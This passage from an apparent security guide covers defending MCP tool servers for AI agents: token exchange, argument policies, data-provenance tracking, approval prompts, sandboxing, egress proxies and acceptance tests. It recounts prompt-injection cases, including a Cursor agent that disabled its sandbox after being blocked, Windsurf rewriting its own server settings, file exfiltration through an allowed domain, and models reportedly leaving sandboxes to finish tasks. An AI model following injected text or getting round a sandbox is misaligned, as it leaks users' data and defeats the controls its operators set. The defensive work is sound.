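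The billing API can accept a forwarded token only if it doesn't check the token's audience. It would then also accept a token that the customer had given to an unrelated calendar tool, so whoever runs that tool could read the customer's invoices. Forwarding also gives the billing API a token that works at the tool server, so someone who breaks into the API can call the tools in the customer's name.

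The specification requires MCP servers to check that each token was meant for them, and den.dev tells client developers never to reuse a token between servers. Servers have broken these rules. Glama's *ADR-005* (2025), a design record for an MCP server that connects to the file-sharing program Nextcloud, classifies the server's earlier token forwarding as a critical vulnerability. The revised server checks that each token was meant for it and no longer forwards tokens.

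Bishop Fox offers two alternatives to forwarding, which have different consequences. The tool server can call the billing API with its own credential, but the API then can't distinguish one customer from another, and everything depends on the ownership check in the tool. Alternatively, it can exchange the customer's token for a narrower one under RFC 8693, an internet standard. The exchange works as follows:

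1. The tool server checks the customer's token, including the audience.
2. It logs in to the login service, presents the token, and asks for a new one that is valid at the billing API and permits only reading invoices.
3. The login service decides whether this tool server may make this exchange for this customer, and issues the new token.
4. The tool server calls the billing API with the new token, and the API checks the audience, the permission and the owner of the invoice.

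| Field | Customer's token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (user) | customer-118 | customer-118 |
| `aud` (recipient) | The tool server | The billing API |
| `scope` (permissions) | Read invoices, write tickets | Read invoices |
| `act` (who acts for the user) | Absent | The tool server |
| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes |

The new token identifies both the customer and the program acting for the customer, so the billing API can log both. Someone who steals the token can read one customer's invoices for a few minutes. RFC 8693 defines the request and the reply but leaves the login service to decide what access to grant, so a carelessly configured service can return a token with as much access as the original.

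### Rules on the tool and its arguments

Ownership checks and narrow tokens keep a call within the user's permissions, but injected text can still lead the assistant to misuse those permissions, as happened in the GitHub demonstration. Preventing that attack requires a rule about what the assistant may do with the developer's access. Ordinary code can check this rule before each call.

A permission rule can depend on the tool ("the assistant may open tickets but never delete them"), the arguments ("refunds of up to $50"), or the origin of the data ("the assistant may not send an invoice to an address found on a web page"). The code that checks the rule has to run in the application or a gateway, where the model can't skip it. An instruction in the model's prompt can state the same rule but can't enforce it.

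*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for setting rules on tools and their arguments. Each policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. It can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as returning an error to the model or asking the user. The policy below is a simplified example in that style.

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "effect": "allow",
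  "conditions": { "to": { "enum": ["anna@example.com"] } },
  "otherwise": "ask_user"
}
```

If injected text makes the model try to send an email to another address, the call still fits the tool's schema. Progent checks the call against the policy before it runs and applies the fallback because the condition fails. The result depends only on the call and the policy, not on how persuasive the injected text is.

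Shi and colleagues also had a language model write the policies from the user's request, which saves work but makes security depend partly on the model again. If the model revises the policies after reading a hostile page, it might add the attacker's address to the permitted ones.

The Progent paper tests the system on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. An early version of the paper reported that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%, and a later version reported 0%, with little effect on the agent's ability to complete tasks. These results depend on policies that fit the benchmark's tasks. A company with less predictable requests would have to write looser policies or refuse more legitimate calls.

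Rules on arguments also don't check where the arguments came from. A policy that lets the assistant email any colleague will allow the email whether the user named the recipient or the assistant took the name from a web page.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps a record of each value's origin. It uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to send their latest invoice to the accountant listed on a shared contacts page. The first model might write this:

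```python
invoice = read_latest_invoice()
page = fetch_page("https://contacts.example.com")
address = extract(page, "the accountant's email address")
send_email(to=address, body=invoice)
```

The first model writes the program without seeing the page, so text on the page can't add a step such as deleting a ticket. But if a hostile editor puts a different address on the page, the second model might return it as the value of `address`. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches two labels to every value and passes them on to anything computed from it.

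| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice` | The billing system | The customer |
| `page` | A page that others can edit | Anyone |
| `address` | Derived from `page` | Anyone |

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow the email if the user typed the address or if the recipient is already permitted to read the contents. Neither is true here, so the interpreter stops the call or asks the customer to confirm the address. The customer asked for an address from that page, so when there is no attack, the question interrupts them for no benefit.

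CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Tasks such as "do what the email asks" are hard to plan in advance because the first model can't see the email. Both percentages come from models available in 2025, so the gap may differ with current ones.

The guarantee covers what the program does with data but doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a hostile page can still produce a false summary. The designers also acknowledge that an attacker may learn private information from indirect signs, such as how many times a loop ran. As in Progent, a policy that is too loose permits harmful calls.

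Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft developed a similar approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and also tested it on AgentDojo. Their work supports the general idea but doesn't replicate CaMeL's results, because it tests a different system.

A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is, on its own, weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defences. The 12 did not include Progent or CaMeL and relied largely on training, prompts or filters, which an attacker can defeat with better wording. Rules in ordinary code don't have that weakness, but an adaptive attacker would look for mistakes in the policies and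 for harmful calls that the policies permit.

### When to ask a person

Sometimes only the user knows whether a call is wanted. For example, a customer knows who their accountant is, but the tool server receives only an invoice and the address to send it to. Asking the user for approval can therefore stop a call that has passed every automatic check. The developer in the GitHub demonstration might well have noticed a request to publish the contents of a private repository.

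The person can decide properly only if the application shows:

- the tool, and the account it will use;
- the final arguments in full, including the destination and any data that will leave;
- where an unusual value came from, such as "this address is from a web page";
- whether anyone can undo the action.

The application should build the approval prompt from the call it is about to execute, because a summary written by the model may repeat an attacker's description. An approval should apply only to the exact arguments shown. If the model later changes one, such as the recipient, the application has to ask the user again.

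Attackers can interfere with what the person sees. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports on attacks that the company Forever Security found in coding assistants. In Cursor, a web page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent then requested approval to run the command, which the developer could give with a single keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since patched the flaw. In GitHub Copilot, a page could put a false address in the address bar, so a user who checked the site's name would have seen the wrong one.

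A more general problem is that users approve calls out of habit. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and one call in 10,000 is hostile. The user would approve harmless calls for 50 days, on average, before meeting a hostile one. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, says that when developers are asked whether to trust a project folder, "everyone just hits 'Trust'", because the assistant is unusable otherwise. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it agrees with what Beretta and colleagues say about users accepting calls wholesale.

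Browser warnings offer better data. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million of them. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, and about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, so people evidently don't approve everything by reflex. The browsers had different designs and different users, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the warnings themselves, and the same percentages may not apply to tool calls.

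The best way to keep people attentive is to ask rarely. For the documentation assistant, the company might divide calls like this:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the manuals | Run | It only reads public text |
| Open a support ticket | Run, and tell the customer | Staff can close a mistaken ticket |
| Email an invoice to an address from a web page | Ask the customer | Only the customer knows whether the address is right |
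| Refund $900 | Ask a member of staff | The customer benefits from the call |
| Fetch the metadata address | Refuse | No customer needs it, so there is nothing to decide |

The refund shows that it matters who approves a call. A customer's approval can protect that customer against injected text, but it can't protect the company if the customer is dishonest.

A prompt can also shift responsibility for a flaw onto the user. Forever found that in Claude Desktop and VS Code, opening a file in a hostile project could let the project read the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because the user had agreed to trust the project, although Anthropic accepted a report from another company a day later. The vendors' position is reasonable if developers assess each project before they agree. Weizman says they don't, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

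To decide whether human approval is enough protection for a particular tool, a developer can assume that the person approves every call. Approval may be an adequate last check if the worst result would be a mistaken email, but a tool that could cause the loss of every customer's records needs a narrower credential or a rule that refuses the call.

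## Sandboxing the tool and limiting its network access

Argument checks and permission rules can have mistakes, and a tool that runs code accepts almost any argument. To contain a harmful call that gets through, a sandbox needs both process isolation, which keeps the tool away from the machine's files and other programs, and egress control, which restricts the network destinations the tool can contact.

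### What to isolate

A developer can isolate the whole agent, the tool server, or only the code that a tool runs. For `fetch_page`, the obvious choice is to isolate the tool server, because it processes pages that strangers wrote. The server needs none of the company's files, so it can run apart from the rest of the application.

Deciding what to sandbox is harder when a tool runs model-written code. The tool's server may hold a credential for storing results, so the developer may want to put only the model's code in the sandbox. Any function that moves data into or out of the sandbox then needs its own checks. Semantic Kernel's download function had none, so an attacker could use it to write files on the host.

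Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different arrangement for each of three products. Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work.

| Product | What runs in the sandbox | Type of sandbox | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Code that the model writes | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer |
| Claude Code | Shell commands and the programs they start | Operating-system restrictions | The process that decides whether to sandbox a command |
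| Claude Cowork | Code that the agent runs | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The agent's main program, local MCP servers, stored credentials |

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither an injected prompt nor a tired user could get a command to run unprotected. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product didn't work. Anthropic moved the main program out so that it could still answer the user and help fix the problem. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the code the agent executes still runs inside.

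Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and some needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. As a result, Cowork's virtual machine does not protect against a local MCP server that the user installs.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the stdio transport in its software kits "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants to run a server with reduced permissions has to enforce the limits themselves.

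### How the isolation technologies differ

Programs open files, start processes and send data through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how they handle these calls.

Linux has several built-in ways to restrict a program. Seccomp filters system calls by type and by the raw values passed with them, so it can stop a tool from starting other programs. But a call to open a connection passes the network address as a pointer, which the filter can't follow, so seccomp can't allow some destinations and refuse others. Landlock lets a program give up access to chosen files and, on newer kernels, to TCP ports. It could restrict `fetch_page` to port 443, but the tool could still contact an internal service on that port.

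A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and networks, with limits on memory and processor time, but the program still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls. Hostile code then has to compromise gVisor before it can attack the host's kernel directly.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. Firecracker, which AgentCore uses for its microVMs, emulates only a few devices, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less code to exploit.

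A developer can compile the tool to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that a runtime executes in a separate block of memory. The tool can't make system calls. It can only call functions that the host provides, so it has no network access unless the host provides a network function. This fits the category that *SideKernel* (2026) calls language-specific isolation, in which the boundary is inside a managed runtime. However, many existing tools depend on libraries that don't compile to WebAssembly.

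| Technology | What it still shares with the host | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp and Landlock | The kernel | *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds |
| Container | The kernel | *Sandlock* considers the set-up disproportionate for a 50-millisecond job |
| gVisor | The kernel, but through far fewer system calls | 2–5 milliseconds per new TCP connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads |
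| Firecracker | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | Starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process and, through it, the kernel | Depends on the runtime and on whether the developer compiles the tool in advance |

The first two rows draw on *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a way to sandbox agents' code without needing administrator rights. The 10-millisecond figure is a design goal, not a measurement. The gVisor figures are from *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, and the Firecracker figure is from *Tracekit Box* (2026), on running each agent job in its own virtual machine. The figures don't come from a common test, so they can't be used to rank the technologies precisely.

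For most tools, the delay is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* puts that time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so even an extra 5 milliseconds per connection adds at most 1%. Slower file reads would matter more for a tool that searches large folders.

The total start-up delay depends on how often the application creates a new sandbox. If a virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to start and an agent makes 20 calls, starting a new machine for each call would add four seconds. Using one machine for the whole session would add only 0.2 seconds, but anything a hostile call left behind could affect later calls.

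A service that runs code for strangers should use virtual machines or at least gVisor, because customers who share a kernel are exposed to its bugs. A container with gVisor is reasonable for `fetch_page`, since the tool runs the company's own code and the main risk is a bug in how it processes a page. On a developer's laptop, built-in restrictions may be the most practical because they start quickly and work with existing programs.

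### Why process isolation does not stop SSRF

Suppose the company moves `fetch_page` into a Firecracker virtual machine and gives it network access so it can read forum threads. The earlier attack on the billing service still works without breaking the isolation, because the forged request uses network access that the sandbox grants.

Every AgentCore session had its own microVM, but Unit 42 found that an SSRF flaw in an agent could have exposed the credentials of the agent's role.

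| What the attacker makes the tool do | Process isolation | Egress control |
|---|---|---|
| Read another program's files | Stops it | No effect |
| Exploit a bug in the host's kernel | gVisor or a virtual machine makes this much harder | No effect |
| Request the billing service | No effect | Stops it |
| Read credentials from the metadata service | No effect | Stops it if the rules cover that address |
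| Send a conversation to the attacker's site | No effect | Stops it unless the rules allow that site |

Limits on file access and network access also reinforce each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read. An agent with unrestricted file access could change a setting or program outside the sandbox to regain network access.

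### Refusing by default and using an outside proxy

With egress control, the operator blocks all of the tool's outbound connections by default and allows only those it needs. A blocklist of destinations would have the same weakness as a blocklist of shell characters.

The operator has to enforce the network rules outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't change them. Many programs read the address of a proxy from the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting, but a program can ignore that setting and connect directly. The operator therefore has to block every route out of the sandbox except the proxy.

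Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a Unix domain socket, a connection between programs on the same machine, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain and asks the user about new ones. On Linux, Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets. The filter is useful because some local services accept commands through such sockets, including Docker, the most widely used container software. A program that can give Docker commands can usually take over the host.

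A proxy can also hold credentials so that the sandbox doesn't have to. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox gets a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks this credential and the destination branch, adds the real access token, and forwards the request to GitHub. Hostile code in the sandbox can misuse the connection within those limits but can't copy the GitHub token.

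Other hosted sandboxes may still contain credentials. Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in the cloud, and found access tokens in environment variables that any program in the sandbox can read. How serious this is depends on what the tokens permit and how long they last.

### A configuration for `fetch_page`

The Docker Compose file below runs `fetch_page` in a gVisor container and lets it connect only to a proxy. The image names are placeholders, and the host must have gVisor installed.

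```yaml
services:
  fetch-page:
    image: registry.example.com/fetch-page:1.4.2
    runtime: runsc                  # gVisor
    user: "10001:10001"             # an account without admin rights
    read_only: true
    tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=32m"]        # the only writable folder of any size
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    mem_limit: 256m
    cpus: 0.5
    pids_limit: 64
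    environment:
      HTTPS_PROXY: "http://172.30.0.10:3128"
    networks: [tools]

  egress-proxy:
    image: registry.example.com/egress-proxy:2.0.1
    networks:
      tools:
        ipv4_address: 172.30.0.10
      outside: {}

networks:
  tools:
    internal: true                  # no route to other networks
    ipam:
      config: [{subnet: 172.30.0.0/24}]
  outside: {}
```

The container mounts no folders from the host and has no passwords in its settings. The application can communicate with the server over stdio, so the server doesn't need an open port. Compose can't limit how long a single call runs, so the application should stop the container if a call takes longer than, say, 20 seconds.

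If the tool's HTTP library ignores `HTTPS_PROXY`, its requests fail, because the `tools` network has no other way out. The proxy makes the outside connection, so it also has to carry out the address checks described earlier. A firewall on the proxy's outgoing traffic provides a second check, with rules in this order:

| Order | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's chosen DNS server, port 53 | Allow |
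| 2 | Private, loopback, link-local and other reserved addresses | Refuse |
| 3 | Any other address, TCP port 443 | Allow |
| 4 | Everything else | Refuse |

The DNS server often has a private address, so the rule that allows it must come before the rule that blocks private addresses. The firewall checks the IP address the tool actually connects to, so DNS rebinding doesn't get past it.

Security groups, the usual firewall on AWS, don't filter requests to the metadata service, so an administrator has to block the service's address on the machine itself or turn the service off. Docker may let a container on an internal network contact services on the host through the network's gateway address. Those services should listen only on loopback, or the host's firewall should refuse connections from the container.

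This configuration still lets the tool send data to any public site, so the proxy should also have a domain allowlist if the assistant needs only known sites.

### DNS as a way out

A sandbox that blocks all connections may still let programs look up domain names. Hostile code can then look up a name such as `secret.attacker.example`, with stolen data in place of `secret`. The sandbox's DNS server has no record of the name, so it queries the server responsible for `attacker.example`, which the attacker controls. That server records the name and can send instructions back in its reply. This technique, called DNS tunnelling, needs no direct connection between the sandbox and the attacker.

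AWS described the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter as having "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026) found that code inside could look up any public domain name. BeyondTrust used these lookups to control the interpreter interactively and, using the interpreter's IAM role, to copy files from S3.

BeyondTrust's method sent up to 60 encoded characters in each lookup, which represent 45 bytes of data. At that rate, sending a kilobyte of credentials takes 23 lookups, while sending a 10-megabyte file takes more than 220,000. Monitoring for unusual numbers of lookups might therefore miss the theft of a password even if it would catch the theft of a database.

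BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, the day Unit 42 independently reported the same flaw. In December, AWS decided to change its documentation instead. It said the service was operating as expected, Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3, and customers who wanted complete isolation should use another mode, in which they control the network. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

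AWS's explanation covers only part of the behaviour, because the interpreter had to look up S3's addresses but not every name on the internet. In a test of Sandbox mode reported on the blog haitmg.pl, AWS's own names resolved but `google.com` and `github.com` did not, so AWS can evidently allow lookups of its own names without allowing all others.

OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classifies the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. The misleading description was still dangerous because, according to Unit 42, customers who trusted the sandbox often gave it roles with more permissions than they would have allowed on an open network.

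In the configuration above, the tool doesn't need DNS, since the proxy has a fixed address and looks up names itself. A proxy with an allowlist should check a name against the list before looking it up. If it does the lookup first, the attacker receives any data encoded in the name, even though the proxy then refuses the connection. Docker forwarded lookups from internal networks to outside DNS servers until its developers fixed this in 2024, so operators of old installations should upgrade.

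### How an allowed domain can carry data out

An allowlist of domains doesn't limit what a program does on those domains. Claude Cowork had to contact `api.anthropic.com` to work, so its proxy allowed that address. A researcher outside the company showed how an attacker could use it to steal files:

1. The attacker put hidden instructions and an Anthropic API key in a file, and the file ended up in the user's shared folder.
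2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It uploaded them through Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy saw an allowed domain and let the upload through, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

Anthropic concluded that allowing access to a domain also allows the use of every function available there. It added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only the session token issued to the virtual machine making the request, so requests with any other key fail. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses.

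Many allowlists have the same weakness because they include code-hosting sites, cloud storage or chat services, where anyone can open an account and receive data. An ordinary proxy can read only the domain of an encrypted connection, which is the same for the company's account and the attacker's. To tell them apart, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, as Anthropic's does, and apply rules to the account, the path or the type of request. The operator must then install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox and protect the proxy carefully, because it can read everything passing through it.

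A narrower connection is often simpler. If a tool needs one file from a storage service, the proxy can serve that file at an internal address and block the service's domain.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This could improve security, because users had been approving roughly 93% of prompts and may read them more carefully when there are fewer. But the 84% figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing prevented.

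In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model and any filter had little basis for flagging it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop such a theft.

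According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, restricts writing to the project folder, and blocks the network by default. The agent might still be able to read credentials, and only the network block would stop it from sending them out. A developer should therefore also deny access to folders that contain keys.

A sandbox can't protect against hostile code that an application runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this type about Claude Code. In the simplest case, someone downloaded a project whose settings file named a command to run at start-up, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

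Isolation also hides activity from defenders. The monitoring software that companies often install on employees' computers can't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic has also seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task, so attempts to get around a sandbox may come from the model as well as from outside attackers.

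*SideKernel* reports that most users of coding agents don't run a sandbox, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal. Poor documentation may be one reason. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog note about Anthropic's article of the same name, complains that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

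A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw in MCP. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected.

Both sides agree on how the program is started. A developer gives the official MCP software kit the name of a program and its arguments. Cantina quotes the Python code that passes them to the operating system, which starts the program. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the program has run. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but a stranger who can change the command can run any program on the machine.

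OX Security found several ways for that to happen:

- The agent platform Letta offered only remote servers in its interface, but its own server also accepted settings for local ones. The researchers altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
- Flowise, another tool for building agents, permitted only certain programs. One of them had an option that runs other commands, so the researchers used that.
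- The coding assistant Windsurf could edit its own MCP settings. Injected text made it add a new server, and Windsurf ran the command without asking the user again.

The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and obtained 10 entries in the public list of vulnerabilities, three of which OX marked as patched when it published the report. These findings are stronger evidence than OX's headline estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. An application that uses the official kit with a fixed command isn't open to this attack, so neither the number of servers nor the kit's 150 million downloads measures how many systems are at risk.

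According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, and it holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to the kit. LangChain, whose software uses the same kit, also said the behaviour was expected.

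The security company ARMO accepts OX's findings but objects to singling out MCP. Developers' computers already contain many files that can start programs, such as task settings for code editors and scripts that run when someone installs a package.

Anthropic and ARMO have a good argument when a developer writes the settings on their own computer. The setting is meant to start a program, and the developer could run the same program without MCP. Their argument doesn't fit Letta, where a customer changed the command and the machine belonged to the company. Anthropic's point about permission doesn't fit Windsurf either, since OX says Windsurf didn't show the user what would change. These are flaws in the applications, but a safer default in the kit could make them less common.

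OX suggested two such defaults. The kit could accept only commands the developer listed in advance, or it could require a setting that explicitly marks free-form commands as dangerous. The setting would take developers very little work, but it would only warn them. The list would need to contain complete commands, including arguments, because a permitted program can start a forbidden one, as the Flowise case shows. A fixed list for everyone would be impractical, since users install new MCP servers all the time.

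Developers can act before the dispute ends. A web platform should keep start-up commands in its own configuration and let customers choose one by identifier, as AutoGen Studio now does. It should refuse requests for local servers even if its interface doesn't offer them. On a personal computer, the agent shouldn't be able to write to its MCP settings file. Users can also start a local server inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox, which limits the files and domains that both the start-up command and the tools can access.

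## Testing the controls and watching for failures

A control can look correct in the code or settings and still fail when the tool runs. Even when a developer turned on AutoGen Studio's login, it didn't cover the MCP addresses, and the validator in Apache Doris's server read only part of each query. To find such faults, a tester has to send tool calls that the control should refuse and check whether it refuses them.

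### A harmless internal target

A tester can test for SSRF with a small internal web server, often called a canary, that a forged request can reach without doing damage. The server holds no real data, returns a random string that appears nowhere else, and logs every connection and request. Each test uses its own path, such as `/test-07`, so the log shows which test got through.

| Canary's log | Tool's result | What it means |
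|---|---|---|
| A request | Contains the random text | The caller can read internal pages |
| A request | Doesn't contain the text | Blind SSRF |
| A connection but no request | An error | The tool connected to a forbidden address, and something else, such as a certificate check, stopped it |
| Nothing | An error | The tool didn't reach the canary |

An empty log proves little if the tool couldn't have reached the canary. The tester should first turn off the checks on a test copy and confirm that the request arrives. The canary should also listen on port 443 and have a certificate that the test copy trusts. Otherwise, the port limit or the certificate check could block the request and hide a broken address check.

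### Acceptance tests for `fetch_page`

The tests below assume the container, proxy and firewall from the previous section. The tester sends each call directly to the tool server as JSON, because a model might refuse to send a hostile value or might correct it, which would hide a missing check.

| Test | Expected result | Layer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| `max_chars` is the word "many" | Error naming the field | Schema validation on the server |
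| The call has an extra field, `headers` | Error naming the field | Schema validation on the server |
| `url` points to a file on the server's disk | "Page not available" | Scheme check |
| `url` contains the canary's private IP address | "Page not available"; canary's log empty | Address check |
| A public domain name resolves to the canary | The same | Address check after the lookup |
| A name resolves to a public test server, then to the canary | Public page or refusal; canary's log empty | Connection to the IP address that passed the check |
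| A public page redirects to the canary | "Page not available"; canary's log empty | Address check on each redirect |
| The reply is huge once decompressed, or arrives one byte at a time | The tool stops at its size or time limit | Download limits |
| A direct caller sends no token | HTTP status 401 | Authentication |
| A direct caller sends a valid token meant for another service | HTTP status 401 | Audience check |
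| Customer 118 requests customer 204's invoice | The same message as for an invoice that doesn't exist | Ownership check in `read_invoice` |
| A program in the container ignores the proxy and contacts the canary | No connection | Container network |

The two token tests apply to a server that accepts HTTP. The tester should instead confirm that a stdio server has no open port. The invoice test uses `read_invoice` because `fetch_page` has no customer records.

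The test program has to recognise when a tool refuses a call. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server reports an unknown tool as a protocol error but an invalid argument in an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true. A program that checks only the HTTP status could count that second kind of refusal as a successful call. The tests should also include a few ordinary pages, because otherwise a tool that refuses everything would pass.

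Remote servers need further login tests. PortSwigger warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it, so the tester should call a staff-only tool by name with a customer's token. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* adds that the server shouldn't rely on a cached token check to accept a call. The tester can check this by reusing a token after it expires. FlowHunt recommends reading the access logs of the services behind the server to detect token forwarding.

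Tools that change something also need a test for repeated calls. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a client that loses its connection before the reply arrives must resend the request with a new identifier, according to the protocol's list of changes. If the request was for a refund and the first one went through, the second could pay the customer again. A tester can cut the connection after a refund but before the reply arrives, resend the call, and check that the customer was paid only once. A server can pass this test by storing a separate identifier for each refund and refusing to pay the same refund twice.

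### Testing each layer with the others off

When several layers block the same call, a test of the complete system passes as long as one of them works. Suppose a software update breaks the proxy's address check but the firewall still blocks private addresses. Every test passes, and nobody notices until someone moves the tool to a network without that firewall.

To find the broken layer, the tester can request the canary four times on a test copy of the system:

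| Address check | Firewall | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The request reaches the canary |
| On | Off | The proxy refuses; canary's log empty |
| Off | On | The firewall refuses; canary's log empty |
| On | On | The proxy refuses; canary's log empty |

With the broken update, the request in the second row would reach the canary.

The same method works for the other layers. Sending JSON directly to the server bypasses strict decoding and tests the schema validation on its own. Running a simple web client inside the container tests the network rules without involving the tool's code. Nobody should turn off checks on the live system, even briefly.

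The application that hosts the model needs its own tests. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. When an old conversation mentioned tools from a server that had since been removed, the model sometimes chose one of them, and none of the four applications checked that the tool still existed before trying to call it. In Cursor, if two servers each had a tool called `send_email`, the application always called the one listed first, even when the model had chosen the other. Cursor classified this as a functional issue, but it is also a security problem if the first server belongs to an attacker, who would then receive the email. A tester can reproduce both cases with two small local servers.

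### Scanners, live probes and manual review

A static scanner can check the code of hundreds of tools in a day, but scanners vary widely in accuracy. Li and Gao built a scanner, MCPInspect, that flagged 377 servers listed in the mcp.so directory. They reviewed a random sample of 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, or 90%. Because the sample was small, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

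getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* reports a much worse result for the site's own scanner. It produced 862 findings on 19 popular servers, and most turned out to be false when the developers reviewed them. Eight servers received the worst possible score, 100, but none of them had a confirmed critical flaw in the code that users run. The server with a confirmed SQL injection flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, scored only 73.

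The two results measure different things. Li and Gao counted servers, while getcommit.dev counted individual findings and didn't publish the exact number that were real. Li and Gao also accepted a finding if an argument reached a dangerous function unchecked, and didn't require a working attack. By that standard, a tool designed to run commands could count as vulnerable. Trend Micro's researchers, who required flaws to be exploitable, confirmed only about 4% of the flags they sampled.

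getcommit.dev's false alarms often had simple causes. The scanner searched each file for suspicious text without following where values came from, and it treated test files and bundled libraries as live code. In MCP's official Python kit, it raised a critical alarm about a shell command whose program name could only be one of three fixed values.

It probably missed real flaws too. All 20 of its serious findings for Google's MCP Toolbox were in test files, but the Toolbox's outgoing requests had the redirect flaw described earlier, and the scanned version most likely had it too. Neither project measured how many flaws its scanner missed, so even MCPInspect's 90% doesn't apply to the servers it didn't flag.

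getcommit.dev concludes that better static analysis isn't the answer and that companies should monitor what agents do. Its results support a narrower conclusion, because they come from simple text matching, whereas Sun and colleagues' program followed values through the code.

Live probing sends calls to a running server. Syed Anas Mohiuddin's scanner, mcp-safeguard, tests for SSRF with three requests: one to an outside server that the tester controls, one that redirects to a restricted address, and one to the metadata service. He has tried it only on servers built for testing. The scanner's description doesn't mention a probe for DNS rebinding, so a server could pass all three tests and still be vulnerable to it. A machine without a metadata service could also appear safe because the third request had nothing to reach, so the company should add its own canary.

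| Method | What it does well | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | Covers much code quickly, including rarely used functions | Firewalls, roles and settings on the live machine; often, whether a dangerous function is intended |
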